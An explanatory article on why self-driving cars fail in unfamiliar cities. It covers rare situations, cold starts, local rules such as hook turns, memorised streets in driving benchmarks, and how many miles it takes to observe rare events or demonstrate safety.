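# Self-driving cars on unfamiliar roads: rare situations, cold starts and learning from few examples

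## What makes a driving situation rare, and what a cold start is

A self-driving car uses sensors and software, instead of a human driver, to watch the road, choose a path, and steer, brake and accelerate. Most self-driving cars that carry the public are robotaxis, which are taxis with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest robotaxi operator in the United States. Its fleet had 4,488 vehicles in late November 2026, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

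Each self-driving car is limited to an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which its developer intends it to drive itself. Companies enlarge that domain roughly one city at a time. Before starting service in a new city, a company collects data there, adapts its models, checks safety and pays for infrastructure, according to Yoo, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm*. They count 11 US metropolitan areas or regions with Waymo service in May 2026, compared with more than 12,000 cities worldwide.

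A system that drives well in the cities where its developers trained it can still fail in a new city if it encounters a road feature, rule or event that was rare or absent in its training data. Researchers and companies want to know why this happens, how quickly a system can learn such cases, and which methods work with little data.

### How a driving system works

A self-driving car first collects data from its sensors. Cameras record colour and texture. Lidar measures distance with laser light and builds a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. Radar measures the range and speed of objects, even in bad weather. Satellite positioning and motion sensors track the car's own position and movement.

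In a modular system, separate parts then handle the data in turn. Kapse (2026) gives the usual order in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*. Perception identifies objects and lanes, prediction forecasts what other road users will do, planning chooses a path, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. Many modular systems rely on a prior map, a detailed map of lanes, signs and signals that the company makes before the car drives itself there. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) point out in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that such maps leave less for perception to work out while driving.

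Dividing the system into parts helps engineers find the source of a fault, but it also lets an error in one part cause errors in later ones. In Kapse's example, one misclassified traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. The system also loses information between parts. Perception typically passes on only a box around each object and a label, so a box labeled "bus" leaves out the flashing lights unless engineers have added a field for them.

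An end-to-end model is one trained network that turns sensor input into a planned path or, in some designs, directly into steering and acceleration. An early example, the 1989 research system ALVINN, fed a small camera image and laser range readings through a single layer of 29 hidden units to produce a steering direction. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla adopted this approach commercially in 2024, when version 12 of its driver-assistance software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one network. The drawback is that engineers often cannot tell why the network made a particular choice.

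Modular and end-to-end systems are also trained differently. Developers of a modular system train its learned parts separately, perception mostly on images in which people have labelled the objects, and write many of the remaining rules by hand. An end-to-end model commonly starts with imitation learning, in which it learns to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it acts, usually in simulation, and training strengthens behaviour that earns reward, such as progress without collisions. Imitation works well for scenes that are common in the recordings but badly where examples are sparse. Nebot and Berrio Perez add that human reactions to unusual scenes may be inconsistent, so even the existing examples can be poor training data. Developers therefore focus reinforcement learning on unusual scenes, some from the fleet and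 some synthetic.

### The long tail and the cold start

In a list of driving situations sorted by how often they occur, the first few, such as following another car or waiting at a red light, would account for nearly all driving. The rest of the list is the long tail, the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a notable share of the risk. An edge case is one unusual situation from the tail.

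The boundary of the long tail is vague. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, complained that people in the field discussed the "long-tail challenge" without clearly defining it, usually meaning a seemingly endless supply of improbable and dangerous scenarios. Some researchers set the boundary by frequency. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* dataset (2025) contains 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours in all, of situations with a stated frequency below 0.03% in daily driving.

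*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that a rare case is not always hard, even for a system whose developers never saw it. The word "case" can also mean anything from a whole traffic situation to a patch of pixels. *nuReasoning* (2026), another collection of long-tail scenes, counts a rare object only if the car has to respond to it, for instance by braking. A horse in the lane would therefore count, but not one in a field beside the road. An automatic rater scores each clip from 1 to 10, with 3 or 4 for something noteworthy that doesn't affect the driving and 9 or 10 for extremely rare events with an imminent risk of collision or a highly atypical hazard.

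The term "cold start" comes from recommender systems, software that suggests films or products based on people's earlier choices. *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes it as the problem of modelling users or items that are new or have few recorded interactions. For example, a new subscriber has rated nothing, so the software has no ratings on which to base suggestions. In driving, a cold start is the period after a system arrives in a new place, when it has little or no driving data from there.

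The analogy holds in that both settings have plenty of data about others and almost none about the newcomer. But a recommender can offer a new subscriber whatever is most popular, and a bad guess wastes an evening. The equivalent for a car would be to drive as people do in the cities it has data from, which goes wrong where the local rule is different. And a company cannot let a driverless car gather its first data by making mistakes among pedestrians.

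Cities differ in road geometry, traffic rules and how road users interact (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*). For example, people drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. Domain shift is the general name for a difference between the conditions a model was trained in and those it drives in.

### Two kinds of novelty

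A situation can be new to a driving system because it is rare everywhere, like a small aircraft on a highway. It can also be common in the new city but missing from the training data, like a local rule about turning at junctions. The table separates how common a situation is from how well the training data cover it.

| | Many examples in the training data | Few or no examples in the training data |
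|---|---|---|
| **Common in the new city** | Following another car; stopping at a red light | A local turning rule; an ambulance of unfamiliar design |
| **Rare in the new city** | Snow in a city that seldom gets any, for a system trained in a snowy one | An aircraft on the road |

The local turning rule is the typical cold-start case, because the move creates the problem. The car will also repeat the error at every such junction, starting on the first day. The aircraft, by contrast, is no more likely to appear in the new city than in the old one, and the system was just as unprepared for it before the move.

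Yoo and colleagues found failures of the local kind when they ran current models on data from outside the usual places. They gave Alpamayo 1.5, a recent end-to-end model, recordings from India and from northern Europe in bad weather, with no further training. It misread traffic lights and gave priority to the wrong road users. SAM3, a general-purpose model that outlines objects in images, missed regionally distinctive emergency vehicles. These examples are hand-picked, and Yoo and colleagues call them qualitative, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. Nebot and Berrio Perez take early commercial operation as a sign that end-to-end models cope with the long tail. The failures cast some doubt on that optimism, because coping with odd scenes in Austin is weak evidence that a model can handle ordinary ones in India.

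One reason for the gap is that most research relies on three datasets from a handful of cities in the United States, Germany and Singapore, although many others exist. Yoo and colleagues counted 647 papers that introduced real-world driving datasets, which now cover nearly 50 countries.

The remedies differ because the supply of examples differs. The traffic code or the map often contains a local rule, and anyone who drives in the city for a day can record many examples of it. Developers can then use fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The method is called few-shot if it needs only a handful of examples, or at most a few dozen. Fine-tuning can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses earlier skills as it learns from the new data.

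A map of a new city can sometimes help a driving model adapt a great deal, even without recordings of local drivers. Wang and colleagues tested a model from Boston in simulated Singapore traffic zero-shot, meaning with no training examples from Singapore, and it reached its goal in 42% of scenes. They then let copies of the model practise against one another on Singapore's map, still without recordings of local drivers, and the success rate rose to over 90%. The test was closed-loop, meaning that the model's actions determined what happened next; an open-loop test only compares a planned path with a recording. However, the scenes lasted nine seconds and success meant reaching a target point, so the results are far from proof that the model would drive safely on a real street.

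A map of Singapore would not prepare a car for an aircraft on the road, and waiting for examples would take too long in any city. Developers have to create the examples, for instance with a world model, which generates how a driving scene would look and unfold. They can also use a vision-language model, trained on images and text, and hope that its general knowledge of aircraft is enough to work out what to do. Whatever developers try, the car will not learn to handle some events, so it also needs safeguards. Out-of-distribution detection flags input unlike the training data. Remote assistance lets people elsewhere answer queries from the car or suggest a path. If that fails, the car should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state.

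### The dispute over "edge case"

"Edge case", the industry's preferred term for a scene a car can't handle, blurs this distinction. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* explains it as a situation so unusual that nobody thought to program the car for it. This description is also something of an excuse, since few people blame a company for what nobody could foresee.

In 2025 Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, applied the term "edge case" to an incident that September in which one of the company's cars drove around a stopped school bus with its lights flashing and stop signs extended. She added that on freeways "the edge cases are different", Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. But school buses stop with their lights flashing every school day, and the incident was not isolated. The Austin school district documented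 23 illegal passings by Waymo cars, according to Education Week (2026). Violations continued after a claimed fix and a recall, as the safety researcher Philip Koopman recounts in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*.

"Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases,'" Jonathan Morrison, head of the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, wrote to developers of driverless systems on 8 July 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). His letter described what he called a clear pattern of interference with police and other first responders. The agency had documented cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called the failure a "functional insufficiency", a term that attributes it to the system's design rather than to the strangeness of the event.

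The excerpts in NHTSA's press release about the letter, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, omit that sentence. Morrison named no company, but The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* said the details pointed toward Waymo. Morrison asked developers to present their solutions in meetings by the end of the month. In late July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill that would require NHTSA to set minimum standards for how driverless cars deal with first responders, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

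Part of the disagreement is about how to measure rarity. Suppose a certain kind of scene turns up once in 100,000 miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once every eight years. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each cover 100 miles a day would encounter it four times a day. As the fleet grows, it encounters the scene more often, even though the rate per mile stays the same. New cities also bring situations for which the cars have no script, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

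Counting per mile is a fair way to judge whether self-driving cars crash less than people do. Waymo claims 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That figure can be right even if its cars keep failing in one kind of situation, for example by stalling in front of ambulances.

The other part is about foresight, and here the label fits the record poorly. When Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, its software engineering director Pierre Kreitmann listed construction and police activity among the things that can be different on freeways. Baron quotes him saying the company had "made sure" its system could handle all the cases it had studied. A year later, Rivers reports, Waymo recalled its entire fleet because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had thought of these situations, but its system had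 not learned to handle them well enough, and fixing that takes different work from anticipating new situations.

### A human driver in a strange town

A licensed driver from Boston who rents a car in Singapore also has a cold start. Driving on the left and some of the signs are new, and it takes a while to learn what other drivers expect at a junction. For the first few days, this visitor probably drives worse than the locals.

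The visitor also brings much knowledge learned mostly outside a car, such as what a child is likely to do near a ball and what a police officer's raised hand means. Nebot and Berrio Perez remark that human drivers handle rare situations "intuitively and conservatively", while engineers may spend years writing rules for them. A driving examiner can leave nearly all of this knowledge untested because every candidate has it, but a driving system has only what its training data and its engineers supplied. Caution also works less well for a driving system. A person who slows down in confusion can usually still see that an ambulance needs to get past, while a robotaxi that stops because it is unsure may block the ambulance.

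Self-driving cars have one advantage over human visitors, who each have to learn the local turning rule for themselves. A developer that has taught the rule to one car can send it to all of them in a software update. But a gap in the training also affects every car with the same software.

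## Why a system fails on local road features it was not trained on

A driving model learns from examples that pair a scene x, as the car's sensors record it, with the right response y. For a planner, y is an action such as braking, and for an object detector it is a box of the right size in the right place. P(x) describes how often each scene occurs in a city, and P(y|x) is the probability that y is the right response to x.

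Training lowers the model's average error over its examples, so common scenes shape the model most and scenes missing from the data do not shape it at all. Moving to a new city can cause errors in two ways. Under covariate shift, the distribution of scenes, P(x), changes, and the car encounters things it has no practice with, although the right response to each is the same everywhere. Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the distribution of correct responses to a given scene, so a familiar scene requires a different response. More data from the old city may help with covariate shift if it happens to include similar scenes, but it cannot correct a response that is wrong only in the new city.

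A system may also fail because other road users behave differently, the prior map is missing or out of date, or the model learned a shortcut that worked only in the old city. These three causes overlap with the two above but deserve separate treatment.

### Things look different: Volvo and the kangaroo

In June 2017 Volvo's technical manager in Australia, David Pickett, told the broadcaster ABC that kangaroos confused the company's Large Animal Detection system. Volvo had put the system in its 2017 S90 and XC90 models to detect deer, elk and caribou, according to the BBC's *Volvo's driverless cars 'confused' by kangaroos*. To the system, a kangaroo in mid-hop appeared further away than it was, then closer when it landed.

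ITS International's *Kangaroos confusing autonomous vehicles* (2017) explains that the system used the ground as its reference for distance. This method fails when an animal is in the air. Suppose a camera is at height h above a flat road, and the software assumes that an animal's feet touch the road. If the animal is at distance D with its feet at height z, the line of sight past its feet meets the road at D × h / (h − z), and the software takes that as the animal's distance. With a camera at 1.5 metres and a kangaroo 30 metres away and half a metre off the ground, the estimate is 45 metres. When the kangaroo lands, the estimate returns to 30 metres.

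Volvo had tested with moose in Sweden. The Drive points out that moose stay fairly level with the road, so those tests could not expose the system's weakness with kangaroos. Kangaroos also change shape more than the software allowed for. Pickett said that a kangaroo's outline differs when it is sitting, standing and moving (Matthews, 2017, *Kangaroos steer self-driving cars astray*).

This is a shift in P(x), because the animal is different but the right response to a large animal in the road is the same in both countries. It is also a typical cold-start problem, because kangaroos are an everyday hazard in Australia. The World Economic Forum (2017) put the number of car accidents involving them at 20,000 a year.

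The headlines about "driverless cars" exaggerated the problem, since the S90 and XC90 had human drivers and Pickett said the problem would not delay driverless cars in Australia. His account included no figure for how often the system misjudged a kangaroo.

### The same scene calls for another action

In most of the United States, a driver at a red light may turn right after stopping if the way is clear. In New York City, the same turn is illegal unless a sign permits it. A model trained on drivers elsewhere in the country could recognise every object at a New York junction and still turn illegally.

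Melbourne's hook turn is a more elaborate example. At some junctions in the city centre where trams run along the middle of the road, a driver turning right must keep to the left, wait inside the junction until the lights for the cross street turn green, and then turn across the other lanes. Australians drive on the left and normally turn right from the lane nearest the centre line, so a model trained in another Australian city would tend to stop in the path of the trams. Signs mark these junctions, but they are of little use to a model that has no examples of how drivers respond to them.

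If two cities require different actions in scenes that look the same, a model whose only input is the scene cannot be right in both, even with better cameras. The model needs another input, such as the name of the city, a map with the local rules, or a sign it has learned to read. That is, it has to learn P(y|x, city) instead of P(y|x).

The best-documented case is a change in which side of the road traffic drives on. In the simulations by Wang and colleagues described above, a model trained on Singapore's left-hand traffic also drove in Boston. In one scene, a car controlled by the model drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. Three of the four controlled cars crashed, and none reached its goal. After the model had practised on Boston's map, all four kept right in the same scene and arrived safely.

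In the same experiments, training the Boston model longer against copies of itself on Boston's roads improved its driving in Singapore somewhat, but far less than training on Singapore's map did.

### Other road users behave differently

The "Pittsburgh left" is a local custom, not a law. When the light turns green, the first driver waiting to turn left goes at once, and oncoming drivers let that car through. An oncoming self-driving car that doesn't expect this may accelerate into the turning car instead of waiting a moment. If the self-driving car is the one turning left, it may hold up a queue of drivers who expect it to go.

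Here the failure is in prediction, where y is what another road user does next. P(y|x) shifts because people in different cities react differently to the same situation. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Vasudevan and colleagues that found significant differences in behaviour between the cities in nuPlan, a large dataset recorded in the United States and Singapore.

This cause is hard to study in simulation. In the main tests by Wang and colleagues, the same model controlled every moving vehicle, so the car never encountered a driver with local habits. Their measure of realistic driving also does not directly assess horn use, signalling or courtesy gestures, and they acknowledge that a map does not reveal local driving culture. The model's success after practice on Singapore's map therefore does not show how well it would cope with Singaporean drivers.

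### The prior map is missing or stale

A system that relies on a prior map cannot operate without one, and even a finished map goes out of date. If a construction crew closes a lane after the survey, the map still shows the lane as open, and the software has to choose between the map and what the sensors detect.

Some systems avoid the problem by drawing a map as they drive, but they do this much worse on streets that are new to them. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) measured the difference with SparseDrive, an end-to-end model that draws a map as an intermediate step. The paper used nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. In the dataset's standard split, many test scenes come from the same streets as the training scenes. In an alternative split by Lilja and colleagues, the test streets are separate from the training streets,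 though in the same two cities.

When SparseDrive was trained and tested on separate streets, the accuracy of its maps fell from 55.1% to 22.3%. The average distance between its planned path and the human driver's path rose from 0.61 to 0.76 metres, and the share of planned paths that ran into something rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. Lilja and colleagues had found similar drops in accuracy in two models that only draw maps.

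One scene in Singapore includes a drop-off zone beside the road. The version of SparseDrive trained on that street drew the zone before the cameras could see it, because it had memorised part of the map. The version trained elsewhere drew only a straight road.

### The model has learned a shortcut

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in training but isn't the reason that answer is right. In recorded traffic, for example, the car ahead usually moves off when the light turns green. A model can therefore imitate human drivers quite well by copying the car ahead and making little use of the signal. It will then follow a driver who runs a red light. Where local law allows turning on red, the model may also follow a car that does so, even when its own route goes straight on.

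The best-measured shortcut is memory of places. Poh and colleagues studied it in NAVSIM, a standard benchmark for end-to-end models with scenes from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. In NAVSIM's first version, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. They cut this overlap to 0.2% by assigning whole districts to either training or testing. They then trained two copies of each model, one on the original split and one on the new split, and compared them on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. For most of these scenes, only the first copy had trained on another drive along the same street.

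The benchmark scores each planned path from 0 to 100, with penalties for collisions, leaving the road and slow progress. For the three models with sensors, the copies trained on other streets scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower. The drop was 1.5 points for a fourth model, which received only data on the car's own motion and so could not recognise a street.

The loss occurred almost entirely on streets that the first copy knew from training. For DiffusionDrive, a model that uses cameras and lidar, the gap was 6.9 points at places that an original training drive had passed in the same direction. Elsewhere it was 0.7 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

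The models also drew roads hidden from every camera almost as accurately as visible ones. In one scene they left out a drivable area that the cameras showed, because it was missing from the labels for that place. Such memory works like a prior map that nobody can inspect or update. Removing the map-drawing part of the training did not remove the memory.

At a wide junction in Boston with no lane markings, both models that had trained on drives through the junction followed the usual path across. Of the two models without that training, one turned right and went off the road, and the other drifted to the left.

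Researchers disagree about whether memory explains high scores in general. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a model's camera input with memories of earlier drives at the same place. The model still matched or beat leading models on NAVSIM without observing the scene, but it did substantially worse on two other benchmarks, Bench2Drive and RealEngine. These results show that a model can score well on NAVSIM without reacting to current traffic, but not that ordinary models do so.

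Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data of DrivoR, a camera-only model, and found no drop in its score. They concluded that memory of places was unlikely to explain driving performance. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data of two other models, both lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. Löwens and colleagues' test includes artificial views from positions off the recorded route, while Poh and colleagues' test uses only original recordings.

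Both findings can be true. Memory clearly raises scores on recorded routes, and Poh and colleagues say their work does not settle what happens on artificial views. DrivoR lost 3.4 points in their experiment with separate districts, so the lack of a drop in the earlier test does not rule out such memory. But memory may not account for all of the 11 points. The model without sensors lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, perhaps because speeds or road shapes are different there.

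### How much performance drops between cities

Boston and Singapore are the usual pair for testing how a model handles a new city, because the nuScenes dataset covers both. Researchers usually train and test on a mixture of the two, which reveals little about how a model would perform in a city it was not trained on. *CityGen* (2026) therefore proposes a benchmark in which models train on all the Singapore scenes and are tested on all the Boston ones. A model trained on both cities provides an approximate upper limit on performance.

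Several recent papers report such tests. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained SparseDrive only on Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore. Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, a paper mainly about adaptation, tested a small version of SparseDrive and VAD-T in both directions between the two cities. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoIRL-AD*, trained the LAW model on Singapore and tested it in Boston. The table gives their results without adaptation, along with those of the Pittsburgh and closed-loop tests. Path error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path.

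| Source and model | Training → test | Measure | Reference result | Result in the new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, SparseDrive | Boston → Singapore | Path error | 0.61 m, in Boston | 1.06 to 1.32 m |
| Yasarla and colleagues, VAD-T | Boston → Singapore | Path error | 0.91 m, both cities | 1.25 m |
| Yasarla and colleagues, SparseDrive (small) | Singapore → Boston | Path error | 0.65 m, both cities | 1.01 m |
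| Zheng and colleagues, LAW | Singapore → Boston | Path error | 0.66 m, both cities | 0.93 m |
| Poh and colleagues, DiffusionDrive | Three other cities → Pittsburgh | Score, 0 to 100 | 85.8, with Pittsburgh in training | 75.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, imitation model | Boston → Singapore | Goals reached, closed-loop | 55%, trained in Singapore | 42% |

"Both cities" means the model was trained and tested on mixed data from Boston and Singapore. The papers calculate path error differently, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

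Every model did worse in the new place, but the move may not explain all of the loss. SparseDrive's reference error of 0.61 metres was measured in Boston, and in the standard nuScenes split, about 85% of the test scenes overlap with training locations. If the Boston test used that split, the model's lower error there may partly reflect memorised roads. In an experiment by Poh and colleagues, SparseDrive's error rose to 0.76 metres when it was trained and tested on separate streets within the same two cities.

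The training method also matters. When Zheng and colleagues added reinforcement learning to LAW, its error in Boston fell from 0.93 to 0.70 metres, still with no training data from Boston. This is close to the 0.66 metres the original model achieved when trained on both cities, so training only by imitation seems to have caused much of the extra error.

Results can also vary widely within a city. The Boston-trained SparseDrive planned a path that would cause a collision in 0.51% of cases in Singapore's Holland Village district and 0.10% in Queenstown, compared with 0.01% in Boston. Rates this low may be based on only a few collisions. It is also unclear which city is harder. *ExpertAD* (2025) describes Boston as more challenging than Singapore because errors were higher in Boston, but VAD-T had the larger error in Singapore.

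All the path errors come from open-loop tests, whereas the closed-loop test by Wang and colleagues lets errors build up. In that test, even a similar model trained on 3,200 scenes from Singapore reached its goal there only 55% of the time, so the move from Boston to Singapore accounts for about 13 percentage points of the Boston model's failures. Most of the remaining failures reflect how little a model learns from imitating 3,200 scenes.

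That test also narrows down the cause. The simulator gave the model the positions of lanes and vehicles directly, so it could not have failed by misidentifying unfamiliar-looking objects. The other cars ran the same model, which rules out local driving habits. The main remaining explanations are the road layout and the side of the road on which cars drive. The failures fit this, since the car left the road in 36% of all scenes and hit another vehicle in about 4%. In another 20%, it ran out of time.

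### Finding the cause of a failure

The same failure can have several causes. A car that stops for no apparent reason at a junction may have misidentified an object, misread a local custom or relied on an old map. Engineers can find out which by correcting or removing one possible cause at a time and rerunning the scene.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test that isolates it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
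| The car misses objects or misjudges their distance or size | Things look different | Give the planner the correct objects by hand and see whether the driving recovers | Train perception on local images or corrected measurements |
| The car breaks the same rule at every junction of one type | The same scene calls for another action | Supply the local rule and change nothing else; for the side of the road, mirror the scene | Add the rule or the city as an input, or fine-tune on local examples |
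| The car hesitates or has near misses around others on roads it otherwise handles | Other road users behave differently | Replay the scene with vehicles that behave as they do in the old city | Record local traffic and retrain prediction |
| Errors cluster where roads have changed or have no map | The prior map is missing or stale | Rerun the scene with a corrected map | Update the map, and train the car to detect disagreements with its sensors |
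| The car scores well in tests but poorly on new streets or when a usual cue is absent | The model has learned a shortcut | Remove the suspected cue, for example by hiding the car ahead or testing on separate streets | Add examples in which the cue gives the wrong answer |

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, trained lidar-based car detectors on each of five datasets and tested them on the other four. One dataset came from around Karlsruhe in Germany, and the others were recorded wholly or partly in the United States. The researchers first converted all five to one format. They counted a detection as correct only if the volume shared by the predicted box and the car's true box was at least 70% of the total volume the two boxes covered together.

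Detectors were much less accurate when tested on data from a different country. On nearby, unobstructed cars in the German data, a detector trained on Waymo's American data scored 13.1%, compared with 82.5% for one trained in Germany. On Waymo's data, the German detector scored 11.9%, compared with 85.3% for the one trained on that data. The gap had many possible explanations, because the datasets differed in sensors, weather and time of day as well as location.

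The first test relaxed the required overlap between predicted and true boxes on the German data. Once the threshold fell below 40%, the detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the one trained locally. They were finding the cars but drawing inaccurate boxes around them.

The second test replaced the size of each predicted box with the car's true size but kept its position and direction. The American detector's score rose from 13.1% to 78.2%, so wrong sizes explained most of the loss. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck about 5 metres long, while Germany's was a compact car of about 4 metres. Lidar measures a car from only one side, so a detector has to estimate the hidden length from the cars in its training data.

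Much of the problem was a shift in P(y|x), because a similar view of the back of a car required a shorter bounding box in Germany. A difference in how German cars look, which the first row of the table would suggest as the cause, does not fully explain the problem.

The remedy required only the average height, width and length of local cars, which sales data can provide. Wang, Chen and colleagues resized the cars in the American training scenes, along with the lidar points inside each box, by the difference between the American and German averages. They then fine-tuned the detector on the altered scenes, and its score rose from 13.1% to 48.7%. Fine-tuning on ten labelled German scenes gave a higher score of 67.0%.

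An even simpler correction, subtracting the average size difference directly from the predicted boxes, lowered the score to 3.9%. The detector had already made its boxes slightly smaller for the smaller cars, so subtracting the full difference made them too small.

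## How often a rare case turns up and how many sightings it takes to learn

Ten labelled German scenes corrected much of the American car detector's error. A survey car could record ten such scenes in minutes because ordinary cars are common on German roads. Rarer cases take longer to collect. The time depends on how far the cars must drive to find each one and how many sightings the model needs before it responds correctly.

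### Miles until the first sighting

Suppose a car has a small chance λ of meeting a certain kind of event in each mile, independently of the other miles. The chance of driving m miles without meeting it is then (1 − λ)^m, which is very close to e^(−λm). *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong et al., 2026) uses the same expression for the chance that a pattern never appears in a training set.

For a 95% chance of at least one sighting, the chance of none must be 5%. Setting e^(−λm) = 0.05 gives λm = ln 20, or about 3, so the fleet has to drive about 3/λ miles, which is three times the average distance between events. A fleet that drives only the average distance has a 37% chance of seeing no events.

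The table applies the formula to a fleet of 50 cars in a new city and to one of 4,000 cars, a little smaller than Waymo's in late 2026. Each car drives 100 miles a day.

| How often the event occurs | Miles for a 95% chance of one sighting | 50 cars | 4,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 miles | 3,000 | 14 hours | 11 minutes |
| Once in 100,000 miles | 300,000 | 60 days | 18 hours |
| Once in 10 million miles | 30 million | 16 years | 75 days |

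The large fleet's miles provide examples of an event only if it also happens where that fleet drives. Cars elsewhere may well be the first to encounter an aircraft on a highway, but they cannot supply examples of an annual procession that closes the streets of one particular city.

The formula assumes that events are spread evenly over the miles driven, but many, such as snow, floods and street festivals, come in clusters. A fleet that arrives in a city in April and drives a million miles by October still has no data on driving there in winter.

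One sighting is also rarely enough to train on. For a 95% chance of at least ten sightings, the fleet has to drive about 15.7/λ miles, roughly five times the distance needed for the same chance of at least one.

### Miles without a failure

The same arithmetic limits what a developer can conclude from a record with no failures. If a system has a chance p of failing in each trial, its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n trials with no failures, a developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For example, a car that stops correctly for 300 school buses in a row might still fail at one bus in a hundred.

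Human driving in the United States results in very roughly one death per 100 million miles. A company would need to run its self-driving cars for about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, a study for the research institute RAND Corporation, found that demonstrating self-driving cars' reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

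Showing that the cars are somewhat better than people takes much longer than showing that they are no worse, because it requires telling two similar rates apart. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. It also criticises the calculation, along with similar ones by Mobileye and Volvo, for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes.

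Fleets have grown a great deal since 2016. At 100 miles per car per day, 4,000 cars cover 300 million miles in about two years, but they would need 34 years to cover 5 billion. A company can now collect enough miles for the simplest of these tests, but only after putting many cars on public roads.

Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, objected that each software update or change in the operating environment potentially invalidates earlier driving experience. A move to a new city is an especially large change of environment. A reply in the same discussion agreed that the assumption of constant conditions is normally wrong but defended the calculation as a best case. If a company's miles are too few to support its claim even under ideal assumptions, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

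### Estimating what the cars have not yet met

The sighting formula needs a value for λ, which nobody has for a kind of event that no car has met. The Good–Turing estimate avoids this problem by treating all unseen kinds together. It gives the chance that the next event will be of an unseen kind as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations.

If we take one observation out of the log and treat it as the next event, its kind is new only if the log contained that kind exactly once. The share of observations whose kind appears only once is therefore a fair guess at the chance that the next event will be of a new kind.

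Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has logged 2,000 unusual events in its home city and that 60 kinds appear only once. The estimated chance that the next event there is of a new kind is 60/2,000, or 3%. The company then logs 200 unusual events in a new city, where 50 kinds appear only once, so the estimate for that city is 50/200, or 25%. If 20 of those 50 kinds are familiar from home and the other 30 are new to the company, the chance that the next event in the new city is of a kind the company has never met anywhere is about 30/200, or 15%.

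The company has to restart the count when it arrives in the new city rather than add the two logs together. If none of the home city's 60 one-off kinds turns up in the new city, and the company had already met the 20 familiar kinds several times, the combined log has 90 kinds that appear once among 2,200 events. The estimate falls to 4%. But that figure applies to an event drawn at random from both cities in the same proportions as the log, which is nine-tenths home city, and the next event will come from the new city.

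The result also depends on how analysts sort events into kinds. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflected red lights is an edge case. Giving the scene its own category, instead of adding it to a large one such as "child near the road", creates a kind seen only once and raises the estimate. The estimate also doesn't measure danger, since a sofa in the road and an oddly painted van each count as one kind.

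### Fixing one surprise at a time

One way to develop a driving system is to drive it until it fails, fix the failure and repeat. Koopman warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that this may not work if surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which many kinds of surprise are each rare but together make up a large share of the total.

For example, a car might meet a surprise once every 10,000 miles in each of two cities. In the first city there are 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in a million miles. After 10 million miles, the developer has almost certainly met and fixed all of them. In the second city there are a million kinds, each of which occurs once in 10 billion miles. After 10 million miles there, the developer has met about 1,000 surprises, nearly all different, and fixing them all reduces the rate of surprises by only 0.1%. The rate of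 surprises alone would not distinguish the two cities at the start. The Good–Turing estimate would do so fairly soon, because almost every kind in the second city's log appears only once.

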